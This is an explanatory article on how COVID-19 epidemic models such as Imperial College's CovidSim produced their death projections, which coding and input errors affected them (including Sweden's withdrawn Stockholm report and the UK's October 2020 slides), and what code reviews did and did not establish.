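# Errors in the epidemic models that guided COVID-19 policy, and why expert review missed them

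## How an epidemic model produces a death toll

An epidemic model is a set of equations or a computer simulation that uses assumptions about how a disease spreads between people to estimate how many would catch it and how many would die. Epidemiologists have built such models since the early 1900s, at first for measles and malaria. In 2020 governments relied on them for decisions such as closing schools or ordering people to stay at home. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), better known as Report 9, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if there were no controls and people did not change their habits. According to *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?* (Von Hoene, Von Hoene and colleagues, 2025), US federal and state officials used a model from the Institute for Health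 Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle, to justify shutting parts of the economy. Models were also the main influence on South Africa's response, according to *Models and muddles in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Nyabadza, Broadbent and colleagues, 2021).

Some of the results that governments relied on were wrong, with some overstating the danger and others understating it. Other results were calculated correctly, but modellers, officials or reporters then stated them more strongly than the assumptions allowed. The public usually sees a death toll as a single figure. The steps that produce it are fewer and simpler than the size of the computer programs suggests.

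### Four groups of people

The standard tool is the SEIR model. It splits the population into people who are susceptible (S), exposed, meaning infected but not yet infectious (E), infectious (I) and recovered (R), and moves them from one group to the next at set rates. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the ancestor of these equations in 1927. With each letter standing for a fraction of the population, they read:

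$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \beta S I - \sigma E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

Each equation gives the change per day in one group. The term βSI is the rate of new infections. It multiplies S by I because each infection needs one susceptible and one infectious person, and it assumes that people mix at random. *Epidemic spreading* (Tomé and de Oliveira, 2020) compares it to the chemist's rule for molecules reacting in a vessel. The constant β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were still susceptible. On average, people become infectious 1/σ days after catching the virus and stay infectious for 1/γ days. The model groups the dead with the recovered, since neither infect anybody, and the modeller counts deaths in a separate step.

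Someone who infects β people a day for 1/γ days infects β/γ people in total. This number is R0, the reproduction number at the start of an epidemic, when no one is immune and behaviour is normal. The reproduction number at any later date is called R, which is unrelated to the R for "recovered". As susceptible people run out, R falls to R0 × S, and the epidemic shrinks once R drops below 1. With an R0 of 2.4, the value Ferguson and colleagues chose for COVID-19, that happens after 58% of people have caught the virus.

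Nobody can observe R0 directly. What health officials see early on is growth, and a Royal Society report on estimates of R notes that the growth rate is the easier of the two to measure. Modellers then convert one into the other. For an SEIR model with a daily growth rate r, the conversion, which follows from formulas in *Inferring $R_0$ in emerging epidemics* (2016), is:

$$R_0 = \left(1+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\left(1+\frac{r}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{r}$$

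The doubling time is the number of days infections take to double during exponential growth. Suppose people take 4.6 days to become infectious and stay infectious for 1.9 days on average, which makes 6.5 days between one infection and the next, the figure in Report 9. A doubling time of five days then gives an R0 of about 2.1, four days gives 2.4, and three days gives 3.0. Misreading the doubling time in early case counts by one day therefore changes R0 substantially, and it changes short-term projections of infections even more. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that, in retrospect, infections in mid-March 2020 were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days. Thirty days of growth multiplies infections by about 276 at the faster rate and about 141 at the slower one.

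The model calculates deaths last, using the infection fatality rate, which is the share of all infected people, diagnosed or not, who die of the infection. This is harder to estimate than the share of known cases who die, because many infected people never take a test. Ferguson and colleagues took their rate from Chinese data and adjusted it to the ages of the British population. The adjustment was large because the estimated risk of death ranged from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people aged 80 and over. Their overall estimate was 0.9%, with a 95% credible interval (the range they thought 95% likely to contain the true value) of 0.4% to 1.4%.

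Deaths also lag infections. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, follow the usual practice of assuming a fixed ratio and a fixed delay between case counts and death counts. If deaths trail infections by three weeks and infections double every four days, infections grow about 38-fold before the first deaths occur.

### Half a million deaths by hand

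For an epidemic that runs its full course, nobody needs to step through the equations day by day. A shortcut, the final-size equation, gives the total fraction infected, z:

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

*Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* (Barril, Bliman and Cuadrado, 2023) derives the final size equation by following one person through the epidemic. In a population of N people, zN catch the virus, and each of them has a probability of R0/N of infecting this person. The person escapes infection only if all zN fail to infect them, which has a probability of (1 − R0/N)^(zN), or about e^(−R0z) in a large population. This probability must equal the fraction of people who are never infected, 1 − z, so 1 − z = e^(−R0z).

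The final-size equation, z = 1 − e^(−R0 z), has z, the share of people infected, on both sides. An easy way to solve it is to guess z, calculate the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* (Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method. With R0 at 2.4, a first guess of 0.5 gives 0.70, which gives 0.81, then 0.86, then 0.87, and the sequence settles just under 0.88. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so about 57 million would be infected. At a fatality rate of 0.9%, 513,000 of them would die.

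That is almost exactly the figure in Report 9, which came from a simulation of every person in the country. The match is partly luck. In Report 9's simulation, 81% of the population was infected, and 0.9% of 81% of 65 million is only 474,000. Its 510,000 deaths imply that nearly 1% of infected people died. Rounding and differences in which age groups caught the virus could plausibly explain the gap. Still, the hand calculation shows that the half a million comes mostly from R0 and the fatality rate, and that the fatality rate matters far more. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 moves the hand total from 466,000 to 529,000 (in Imperial's simulation, from 410,000 to 550,000). Raising the fatality rate from 0.4% to 1.4% moves the hand total from 228,000 to 798,000.

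The equation rests on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that everyone mixes alike, so an infectious person is as likely to meet a stranger at the other end of the country as a spouse. In reality, people meet the same contacts repeatedly, and a virus that enters a household of four soon runs out of new people to infect there. This is probably much of the reason why the simulation produced fewer infections than the equation. The second assumption is that no one changes behaviour. Barril and colleagues state that the derivation fails if people grow more careful as the disease spreads, because someone infected late then has less chance of passing it on than someone infected early. In that case there is generally no simple formula, and the modeller has to run the equations through time. Tomé and de Oliveira show that including an exposed stage slows the epidemic but does not change its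 final size, z.

### Three kinds of model

The SEIR equations do not include schools, so they cannot be used as they stand to estimate the effect of closing them. Individual-based simulations can, and CovidSim, the program behind Report 9, is one. It places simulated people on a map of population density, groups them into households that match the census, and assigns them to schools and workplaces of realistic sizes. It then draws infections at random among people who share a place or live near each other. With the settings in Report 9, about a third of transmission happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and the rest in the wider community. Such programs represent interventions as changes in contacts. For isolation of the sick, Report 9 assumed that 70% of households complied and that people with symptoms cut their contacts outside the home by 75% for seven days. The modellers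 had to choose all these numbers, and some were little better than informed guesses in March 2020. Von Hoene and colleagues reviewed 536 COVID-19 studies of this type and found that 294 explored behaviour or policy, while only nine made real-time forecasts.

Other modellers work backwards from deaths. They take the daily deaths a country recorded, assume a fatality rate and a delay between infection and death, and infer how many infections must have come before. From the rise and fall of those infections they estimate R week by week, then attribute drops in R to measures that began around the same dates. The software package *Epidemia* is built for this. The paper that introduced it, *Epidemia* (2021), includes a worked example, meant only as a demonstration, that moves every British measure three days earlier and calculates a new curve of deaths. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions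 on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) used a model of this kind to estimate that measures in 11 countries had saved about 3.1 million lives by early May 2020. The weak point is the assumed fatality rate. If it is halved, the same deaths imply twice as many infections, which changes both the estimated immunity in the population and the predicted course of the epidemic. Brouwer and colleagues describe a similar problem with case counts. A large population at risk with a small share of its infections reported fits the data as well as a small population with a large share reported, and distinguishing the two requires outside evidence, such as antibody surveys.

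The simplest models fit a curve to recent data and extend it, without necessarily representing susceptible people or the contacts between them. IHME's first COVID-19 model was of this kind. In a modest use of this method, Brouwer and colleagues fitted exponential growth to four weeks of Michigan data from autumn 2020 and extended it by two weeks. They projected 6,600 reported cases a day, with a 95% interval from 4,100 to 12,000. They regard projections beyond two weeks as generally unreliable, because people and governments react to the epidemic and change how fast cases grow.

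### Forecast, scenario projection, counterfactual

The same program can produce different kinds of claim, and confusing them has caused as much trouble as errors in arithmetic. A forecast states what will happen, while a scenario projection states what would happen if listed conditions held. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by who has to account for the uncertainty. A forecaster has to allow for everything that might change, including what the government does next, and combine it all into one distribution of outcomes. A scenario modeller fixes some of those things in advance and usually doesn't estimate how likely they are. The distinction can blur, since forecasters make assumptions too, and a set of scenarios with a probability assigned to each amounts to a forecast.

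A counterfactual is a model's estimate of what would have happened if a past decision had been different, for example if the British measures had started three days earlier.

The death toll a model produces depends heavily on the conditions it assumes. A March 2020 paper, which a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes, estimated that 464,000 people would die in the UK with no interventions, and 339,000 if a mixture of people's own caution and some official measures cut R by 25%. Each figure applies only under its own assumptions, so a reader who wants a forecast still has to decide which assumptions are closer to the truth. The Imperial team wrote in *COVID19 Report 12* (2020), ten days after Report 9, that its figures "are not predictions of what is likely to happen". Such figures continued to be called forecasts. In *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report,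 Marc Baguelin of Imperial College warns against using that name for projections, scenarios and worst cases alike.

A forecast of deaths for next Friday can be checked against that day's count. A scenario projection can be checked this way only if its assumed conditions held, which they seldom do exactly. A counterfactual has no observed count to compare with, because its conditions never occurred. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) illustrates the problem with scenario projections using vaccination. Modellers project the size of an epidemic for low and high uptake, and real uptake then falls somewhere between. Two models can be equally wrong at the real uptake but have very different errors at the low and high values they were built to compare.

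### Where a fault can enter

Deliberate errors in the hand calculation can show the kinds of fault a model may contain. Suppose a programmer types the final-size formula and forgets the z in the exponent. The program calculates 1 − e^(−2.4), which gives 91% infected and 532,000 deaths. This is a bug, meaning that the code does something its author did not intend. The total looks plausible, and the formula in the accompanying paper would be correct. A rough check by hand would catch a total that was ten times too big, but not this error.

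A wrong input may well appear in the paper itself. Report 9 printed its 0.9% fatality rate and the interval around it, but readers could not tell whether the rate was right, because the evidence to settle it did not yet exist in March 2020. Data from one country may also be a poor guide to another. Nyabadza and colleagues object to the use of Chinese data to predict South Africa's epidemic, because South Africa has crowded housing, a large informal economy and a different pattern of daily contact.

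Structural assumptions are the rules of a model rather than its numbers, such as the assumption that everyone mixes alike or that behaviour stays fixed. A careful paper lists them, and readers can then object to them, but readers usually cannot tell how much the answer depends on an assumption without changing it and running the model again. According to *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026), a model can also be accurate over the short term while its structure is wrong. This is plausible early in an epidemic, when nearly every model produces the same exponential curve.

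The wording of a result can also introduce an error. A model may show that 510,000 people would die if nobody did anything, and a summary, minister or headline may then report that 510,000 people will die. Readers can find this error by comparing the conclusion with the conditions in the methods section, without checking any code or mathematics. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told a UK Parliament committee that modellers should give a range of outcomes under carefully specified scenarios, because a single prediction does not help.

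A patient reader can find overstated wording, and can find bad inputs and dubious structure if the paper discloses them. Finding bugs requires the code and its input files. In the review by Von Hoene and colleagues, 92% of the 536 studies described their assumptions and 65% disclosed limitations, but only 41% shared their code. For the other 59%, an outsider who suspected a bug could ask the authors for the program or reimplement the model from its description. Reimplementing is slow, and large simulations have many minor settings that never make it into the paper, so a difference between the two versions may come from a bug or from an unreported setting.

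## The CovidSim code and what its bugs changed

When Report 9 came out on 16 March 2020, outsiders could not search CovidSim for bugs because Imperial had not published the code. Neil Ferguson created the program in 2005 to model influenza, according to *The Challenges of Replicating the Ferguson Model*, a University of Manchester poster by Saunders. He and his colleagues published peer-reviewed papers based on it in 2005 and 2006. By most accounts, the program was a single file of about 15,000 lines of C. *Epidemiological Agent-Based Modelling Software (Epiabm)* (Gallagher, Bouros and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later rewrite of the model from scratch, explains that the original team needed the code for a paper with a deadline and never meant others to extend it. Two weeks after Report 9, Ferguson told *The Times* that the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". *Enhancing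 Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (Habli, Sujan and colleagues, 2020) quotes the remark as a reason for stricter standards.

Imperial put a version of CovidSim on GitHub in April 2020, after programmers from Microsoft and GitHub and the video-game developer John Carmack had helped tidy it. The released program had about 30 files, though one of them still held half the code. It differed from the program used for Report 9. The helpers had restructured it, and it used an open population map, WorldPop, instead of a closed one, LandScan. Critics wanted the original, but Ferguson held it back because, according to The Spectator Australia, the undocumented code would make little sense to outsiders. Ecosyste.ms' *mrc-ide/covid-sim issues and pull requests*, an index of the GitHub discussions, lists a thread of 119 comments on whether to publish the original.

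A few outsiders eventually ran the original code. Computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań, whose study appeared in February 2021, used it to reproduce Report 9's results exactly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This rules out the worst suspicion, that the program never produced the published numbers. The team could not get the same results on a Linux machine, and did not investigate further because Imperial no longer supported that version. The mismatch could have come from compilers rounding numbers in slightly different ways, which is usually harmless, or from a hidden bug, and they did not find out which.

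### Same seed, different epidemic

CovidSim decides who infects whom using a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into numbers that look random. Changing the seed changes the simulated epidemic, which lets modellers measure how much the results vary by chance. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so two runs with the same seed and settings should produce identical epidemics. If they don't, a programmer who edits the code and sees the output change cannot tell whether the edit caused it.

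Researchers at the University of Edinburgh found a case where CovidSim failed this test. Before anyone catches the virus, the program assigns each simulated person to a household and, where relevant, a school or workplace. This takes a long time, so the program can save the finished network to a file and load it in later runs. The Edinburgh team did two otherwise identical runs, the second of which loaded the network saved by the first. In a GitHub comment, they described the results as "quite different". The comment reached the *Telegraph* and from there a weather forum thread, *Corona virus* (2020).

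A commenter on *Quiz* (2020), a blog post about the dispute, traced the cause. When the program built the network and simulated the epidemic in the same run, it seeded the random number generator once. When it loaded a saved network, it seeded the generator twice, so the epidemic began at a different point in the sequence of random numbers. A shift of even one draw changes what every later number is used for. A number that had determined whether a pupil in Leeds infected a classmate might instead be used for a bus driver in Kent. The second run was therefore equivalent to a run with another seed. Both results were valid as random draws, but this was a bug because the program was not doing what its developers intended.

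The commenter says the developers fixed the bug two days after it was reported. He also says the programmers introduced it when they added the save-and-load option while cleaning up the code, so the version behind Report 9 never had it. This is one person's reading of the public record. It is plausible, but only someone with the original code could confirm it.

Timing probably explains part of why two legitimate draws could look "quite different", as *Quiz* also suggests. If infections double every five days, a run that takes off five days late has half as many deaths on any given day of the growth phase as one that takes off on time, but ends with almost the same total. Comparing two single runs on one date therefore exaggerates the difference. Finding out whether the final tolls differed by more than chance would take a batch of runs under each method.

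Running CovidSim on several processors caused a separate problem. To save time, the program split the job of filling schools and workplaces among threads, which are streams of work that run side by side. Each thread filled one place at a time by picking people at random from those still unassigned in nearby squares of the map. Each pick lowered a square's count of unassigned people by one, so when two threads drew on the same square, the first pick affected the second. The order depended on tiny differences in processor timing, so the same seed could produce slightly different schools. Programmers call this a race condition.

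A programmer posting as tomgreen66 (2020) reported the race on 5 May 2020 in the GitHub discussion *The codebase is deterministic*, after running a checking tool over the code. One of CovidSim's developers replied that the team knew about it and was content with it. The developer said that locks in the code stopped the threads from corrupting each other's data, and that the race only shuffled a few people between workplaces, producing another, equally valid random network. Running the threads in parallel cut the job from hours to minutes. Once the network was saved to a file, every later run with the same seed and number of threads gave exactly the same results.

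tomgreen66 was not convinced. A thread might choose a person on the basis of a count that another thread had already lowered, and this could bias the choice slightly. He was right in principle, since nobody knows the probability distribution of a race, whereas the distribution of a random number generator is known by design. In practice the effect seems to have been too small to notice. Later that month the team made the step single-threaded and reported no significant change in results.

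A third source of variation is deliberate. Each thread has its own list of random numbers, so a run on 16 threads differs from a run on 32 even with the same seed. Imperial College London's *COVID sim*, the guide that accompanies the code, guarantees identical results only with the same seeds and number of threads.

Chance measurably affected the death estimates in Report 9, because the report gave the result of a single simulation for each scenario. For a scenario in which strict measures switched on and off according to intensive-care admissions, it gave 8,700 deaths. The released program, averaging over many runs, gives 9,500, or 9% more, although other changes to the program may account for some of the difference. Chance matters most when deaths are few. In the scenario with 510,000 deaths, most of the random variation averages out across tens of millions of simulated infections.

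### "A buggy mess"

In early May 2020 Lockdown Sceptics, a website opposed to the British lockdown, published a review of the released code by "Sue Denim", a pun on "pseudonym". She said she had been a senior software engineer at Google, according to Daily Friend's *Why the secrecy* (2020). Her main complaint was that identical inputs gave different outputs, and she also criticised the lack of tests and the poor documentation. She concluded that journals should retract every paper based on the code and that a new team should take over Imperial's modelling, as quoted in Behind the Black's *The epidemic model that panicked the world was junk*. The *Telegraph* then quoted experts who called the code "totally unreliable" and "a buggy mess". Opponents of lockdowns, including Legal Insurrection in *Imperial College model used to justify UK and U.S. lockdowns*, repeated one expert's remark that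 his industry would fire anyone who wrote such code.

Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, reviewed the complaints in Communications of the ACM, a professional magazine. Critics said that much of the code had no comments, that C was an odd choice for simulating people, and that the team had buried assumptions in the program that readers would have to reverse-engineer. Wooldridge regarded these complaints as in some sense superficial. He considered the claim that the same seeds could give different results more fundamental, because such a model would not be reproducible. He concluded that the criticism of the team's working habits was perhaps justified, but that later analysis had not found the software fundamentally flawed.

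The anonymous review treated the seeding bug, the thread race and the effect of thread count as one fault, which made the program look far less stable than it was. It also judged the cleaned-up version, which may have had a bug that the original lacked. The complaint about tests is stronger, because a simple test comparing a run from a saved network with a run from a fresh one would have caught the seeding bug before release. The call for retractions needed evidence that the faults changed published conclusions, and unrepeatable runs alone do not show that.

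Carmack's view was kinder. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes him as saying that the code had "fared a lot better" under analysis tools than much modern code. He and others did find bugs, but generally "in paths that weren't enabled or hit", meaning parts of the program that the simulations never ran. This is plausible because the program was old and still had inputs, such as those for vaccination, that the COVID-19 runs did not use. However, Carmack said this in April, before the argument over repeatability, and he had worked on the release himself. Such tools look for suspicious code, so they cannot detect a wrong assumption about how people mix.

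Users kept reporting faults after that. One found a variable that the program read before giving it a value. Another thought a distance calculation used the wrong scale, apparently only on maps with wrap-around edges, and that query was still open four years later.

### What the CODECHECK certificate established

On 29 May 2020 CODECHECK (2020), a project that reruns the code behind scientific papers, issued a certificate for Report 9. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge computational neuroscientist who co-founded the project, reran the simulations on the computing cluster of the university's applied mathematics department, with help from his colleague Kacper Kornet. Imperial supplied the program and the scripts that summarised its output.

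Press coverage tended to merge two separate comparisons. Eglen first compared his output with what Ferguson had obtained from the same released code, and the two were identical. He then compared the released code's output with the numbers printed in March and found small differences, "mostly under 5%". Imperial College London gave three reasons for them: the program no longer had the thread race, the population map was different, and each figure was now an average of ten runs. Because all three changed together, the certificate doesn't show how much the race contributed, and the changes could have partly cancelled out. But if the race had moved death tolls by, say, 30%, the other two changes would have had to offset most of that in result after result, which is hard to believe.

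The check covered less than the headlines implied. *CovidSim Report 9*, the set of rerun files that Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon archived at Imperial, reproduces four tables of British results, so the check did not cover the report's projection for the United States. The University of Cambridge stated that Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and he pointed out that rerunning a program does not show that it is correct. For example, the hand calculation with the missing z would also receive a certificate, because it gives the same wrong answer, 532,000 deaths, on every computer.

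Catching an error of that sort requires a second program, or at least a second way of reaching the answer. Gallagher and colleagues, a group based mainly at Oxford, wrote such a program, with tests that run every line of it. They ran their version and CovidSim on an epidemic in Gibraltar, which has about 34,000 people, and found strong agreement, with weekly cases peaking in mid-to-late April in both. This is only limited reassurance, because they compared graphs for one small territory and took their default inputs from CovidSim, so the comparison would not reveal a bad input. Graeme Ackland of the University of Edinburgh reported in The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) that his group had also looked at the code and replicated Report 9's results, including one on school closures that they had at first taken for a mistake. They used Imperial's program, so their check was closer to Eglen's than to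 a rewrite.

The best evidence against a serious bug in the projection of 510,000 deaths may be a hand calculation with the final-size equation, which uses none of CovidSim's code and gives nearly the same total. A bug that doubled or halved the projected deaths would have been obvious from the comparison. The scenarios with interventions can't be checked this way because they depend on how the program handles closures, households and intensive care thresholds, so a moderate bug could go unnoticed there much more easily.

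### 940 inputs and the few that mattered

The team that ran the original code on Azure mainly studied how much CovidSim's output changes when its inputs are uncertain. They counted 940 inputs in the released version, many of which had no role in COVID-19 runs. With advice from the program's developers, the team tried varying 60 of the inputs and kept the 19 that had a noticeable effect. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range, treated all values in the range as equally likely, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

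Both scenarios combined isolation of cases, household quarantine, school and university closures and general social distancing. The closures and distancing switched on when weekly intensive-care admissions rose above one threshold and off again when they fell below another. The stricter scenario produced 9,500 deaths in the released program, but the average across all the runs was almost double that. Report 9's figure was near the bottom of the middle 68% of results, and the highest results were five or six times that figure. Results spread further upward than downward because epidemic growth multiplies, so an input change that speeds up transmission adds more deaths than an equal change in the other direction removes.

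To put one number on this, the team used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{average coefficient of variation of the output}}{\text{average coefficient of variation of the inputs}}$$

The relative spread of the inputs averaged 0.195, so a typical input varied by about a fifth of its value. That of the output averaged 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, which gives amplification factors of 3.1 and 2.0. According to the study's summary, the code magnifies uncertainty "by up to 300%", meaning the relative spread roughly triples, and only in the stricter scenario.

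Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one. One was the latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which mattered mainly at the start. The other two were the delay before people with symptoms isolated and how much social distancing cut contacts in the wider community. Both describe how people would behave under rules Britain had never tried, so nobody could have measured them by mid-March 2020. Inputs about geography mattered comparatively little.

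A correct program would produce much the same tripling, so it is not a sign of bad code. Under plain exponential growth with a doubling time of five days, infections grow 64-fold in 30 days. If the growth rate is 20% higher, they grow 147-fold, so a 20% error in the input more than doubles the output. The study does show that a single published death toll for a scenario like this was close to meaningless without a range.

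The study is less relevant to the projection of half a million deaths, because the team held R0 fixed and tested only scenarios with strong interventions. Without interventions, the size of the population limits how many people can catch the virus, and the uncertainty in the death toll comes mostly from the fatality rate, as in the hand calculation.

### Should epidemic models meet aircraft standards?

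Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, argue that engineers should build programs like CovidSim the way they build aircraft controls. Software standards already vary with the damage a failure could do, so a program for private use needs almost no paperwork and a flight controller needs a great deal. Horner and Symons hold simulators that guide national policy to the flight controller's standard because an error in one could lead to many deaths. They also cite studies, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, in which software built without a formal process had at least ten times as many errors as software built with one. They want funding agencies to make the standards compulsory for models that directly affect public policy.

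CovidSim did badly by that standard. They found no public specification of what the program should do, no design documents, no test plan and no maintenance manual. About half of the code had extremely high complexity, a measure of how many different routes the computer can take through it, and the program hardly checked whether its inputs were plausible. They could judge only what was public, which may have misled them about testing. They found no official regression tests, which rerun old cases after each edit to see whether the output has changed, but the developer who answered tomgreen66 said the team ran such tests on every change.

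Following the engineering standards would probably not have changed Report 9's headline figures by much. The printed figures differ from the corrected program's by less than 5% in most cases, and by 9% in the strict scenario described above. Wrong inputs could have shifted the projected death toll several times further, and a program can meet every standard and still use the wrong fatality rate. Meeting the standards would also have taken time. Horner and Symons estimate about ten pages of design documents for each page of code, or some 2,200 pages for CovidSim's 11,000 statements at 50 to a page. Wooldridge reports Ferguson's view that there was no time for formal engineering in March 2020, which is hard to dispute given that infections were doubling about every four days.

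Urgency is a weaker excuse for the 15 years before the pandemic. The team built CovidSim for pandemic planning and could have documented and tested it between pandemics, which is why Wooldridge recommends that countries prepare national models in advance. The checks that showed CovidSim's bugs were minor took place after the lockdown had begun, so ministers had no way of knowing in March that the code was sound enough.

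Habli and colleagues propose using assurance cases, which would cover a model's inputs as well as its code. In the nuclear and rail industries, where the method comes from, developers must argue in writing that a system is safe, with evidence for each step, so that others can challenge the argument. Their example is Report 9's assumption that 30% of patients admitted to hospital would need critical care, meaning invasive ventilation. The figure, taken from early reports in Britain, China and Italy, was a significant overestimate. In many countries "critical care" also includes non-invasive breathing support, and British doctors were at first following official advice to ventilate early. An intensive-care doctor might have spotted the problem in a few minutes without reading the code.

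## Errors that altered published figures

CovidSim's bugs barely changed its projected death tolls, and late in 2020 specialists still knew of no prominent case in which a bug had changed results more. Lucas, Pollington and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Responsible modelling* that they had not heard of anyone finding bugs in a high-profile infectious disease model after publication. They suspected that such bugs existed but had gone unnoticed, because modellers often kept their code private and outsiders rarely tested it.

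In *An Exploratory Characterization of Bugs in COVID-19 Software Projects*, Rahman and Farhana (2020) collected 550 bug reports from 129 open-source projects. One report described a scenario model that assumed 40,000 intensive care beds instead of 1,000 and did not raise the death rate when hospitals ran out of beds. Both errors would make the model underestimate deaths in an overwhelmed health service.

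Errors altered published figures in at least three prominent cases: a Swedish government report, the slides at a British press conference and a paper in *Science*.

### Stockholm's 999 hidden infections

On 21 April 2020 the Public Health Agency of Sweden published a model of the epidemic in the Stockholm region. Sweden had no lockdown, so people at home and abroad were watching how far the virus had spread. According to AFP's *Swedish capital has past virus peak, say officials* (2020), the agency estimated that infections had peaked on 15 April, when 86,000 people had the virus, and assumed that tests had confirmed only about one case in 1,000. Reuters reported that the agency projected about a third of Stockholm would have had the virus by the start of May.

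If one infection in 1,000 was confirmed, there were 999 unrecorded infections for every confirmed case. Stockholm had 6,200 confirmed cases that day, which would imply 6.2 million infections in a region of about 2.4 million people. The ratio is also impossible for Sweden as a whole, where 15,322 confirmed cases would imply 15.3 million infections in a population of just over 10 million.

Swedish journalist Emanuel Karlsten raised the national version of this problem during questions at the agency's press conference, according to *Sweden Health Agency Withdraws Controversial Coronavirus Report* (Nikel, 2020). Less than 24 hours after the report made headlines, the agency withdrew it and announced on Twitter that it had found an error. It issued corrected figures on 23 April, two days after the original. AFP's *Sweden passes 2,000 deaths from coronavirus* (2020) gives most of them, and Hot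 Air (2020), an American political blog quoting a news report, gives the new ratio of infections to confirmed cases.

| | 21 April | 23 April |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per confirmed case | about 1,000 | 75 |
| Date of the peak | 15 April | 8 April |
| People infected at the peak | 86,000 | 70,500 |
| Share of Stockholm infected by 1 May | about a third | 26% |

The ratio fell 13-fold, while the number infected at the peak fell by only 18%. The news report on Hot Air attributes the error to a wrong variable in the model. Cornucopia, a Swedish blog, had concluded from the original document that the agency made a slip in the summary and the slides, which did not necessarily affect the calculations. The main table in the agency's report partly supports Cornucopia's explanation. Dividing the table's estimate of about 450,000 people infected by 11 April by the 6,200 confirmed cases of ten days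 later gives 73, close to the corrected ratio. But the agency also moved the peak by a week and lowered it, so the error probably went beyond the wording.

The agency could keep its total despite the bad ratio because it had other evidence for the total. *Relationship Between Odor Intensity Estimates and COVID-19 Prevalence Prediction*, which used the agency's corrected results, describes a SEIR model that drew on tests of 738 randomly chosen people in the region. The model assumed that 98.7% of infections went unreported, or about 77 infections per confirmed case, compared with 1,000 for the 99.9% implied by the first report.

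A larger problem remained after the correction, because the whole modelled epidemic depended on a share estimated from very few positive tests. About 2.5% of the 738 people in the random sample had the virus, or some 18 people. With so few positives, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.5% to 4%. A month later the agency had antibody results, which show who has already had the virus. Krisinformation.se, the Swedish authorities' emergency information site, reported that 7.3% of blood samples taken in Stockholm in late April contained antibodies, and noted that this reflected the epidemic earlier in the month. The original report's range for 11 April was 300,000 to 650,000 people, or 13% to 27% of the region, so even its low end was well above the measured 7.3%.

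Swedish experts disagreed about how bad this was. Anders Tegnell, the chief epidemiologist, called the result a "little lower" than expected and said it fitted the agency's models "pretty well", according to CNN (2020). Tom Britton, a professor who had helped devise the model, found it "surprising" that the forecasts were "so wrong" (Payne, 2020, *A new Swedish coronavirus antibody study*). Britton's reading fits the numbers better, because *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling* estimates that roughly 11% of the region had been infected by the end of the first wave, less than half of what the corrected report had expected by 1 May.

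Both mistakes made the virus look milder than it was. Cornucopia divided Stockholm's 1,053 deaths by the report's 450,000 infections, got a fatality rate of about 0.25%, and remarked that the virus did not seem especially deadly. If 7.3% of the region, or about 174,000 people, had been infected, the rate would have been 0.6%. The ratio of 1,000 would have given one death for every 5,900 infections, which was implausibly low given conditions in the hospitals.

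### The slides of 31 October 2020

The British error was in the opposite direction. On 31 October 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced a second lockdown for England at a televised press conference, where his advisers showed a chart with four scenarios for daily deaths. The worst reached 4,000 a day. Lord Lamont, a former chancellor, objected in the House of Lords on 9 November that this was more than Brazil was suffering with three times the population, according to Hansard (2020), the official record of Parliament.

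The scenario was out of date. Lord Rooker, a Labour peer, pointed out that the small print dated the information to early October, and the epidemic had slowed since then. Lord Bethell, the health minister answering for the government, said while making a different argument that hospital admissions had been doubling every eight days at the start of September, every 14 days at the start of October and every 20 days by the end of October.

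Over eight weeks, admissions that double every 14 days grow 16-fold, and admissions that double every 20 days grow sevenfold. A projection that extended the early October growth rate for eight weeks would therefore end with more than twice as many patients, and later deaths, as one that used the rate on the day of the press conference. This comparison shows how quickly such a chart becomes outdated, though it does not reconstruct the 4,000 scenario, which had its own assumptions.

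The government also had to correct one of its charts. When Lord Lamont asked why it had changed the graph of four scenarios, Lord Bethell admitted to a "presentational error" and said that the data behind the chart's "central case" had been right. A chart of four competing scenarios has no obvious central case, so he may have been thinking of another slide that showed a single projection with a range around it. Lord Lilley, who had asked the original question, spoke of reissued "charts" in the plural. Neither the minister nor the peers gave the values before and after the correction, so the House did not learn how large the error was.

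The Office for Statistics Regulation, the statistics watchdog, had already complained about a lack of openness in a statement on 5 November, five days after the press conference and on the day the lockdown began. In a letter that UK Parliament published, its head, Ed Humpherson, wrote that such information "should be available to all in an accessible form", with its context and sources explained. He also promised to raise any case of the government publicly using unpublished information. Lord Bethell accepted the criticism and blamed the speed at which officials had prepared the press conference. He stressed that the regulator had not faulted the statistics themselves.

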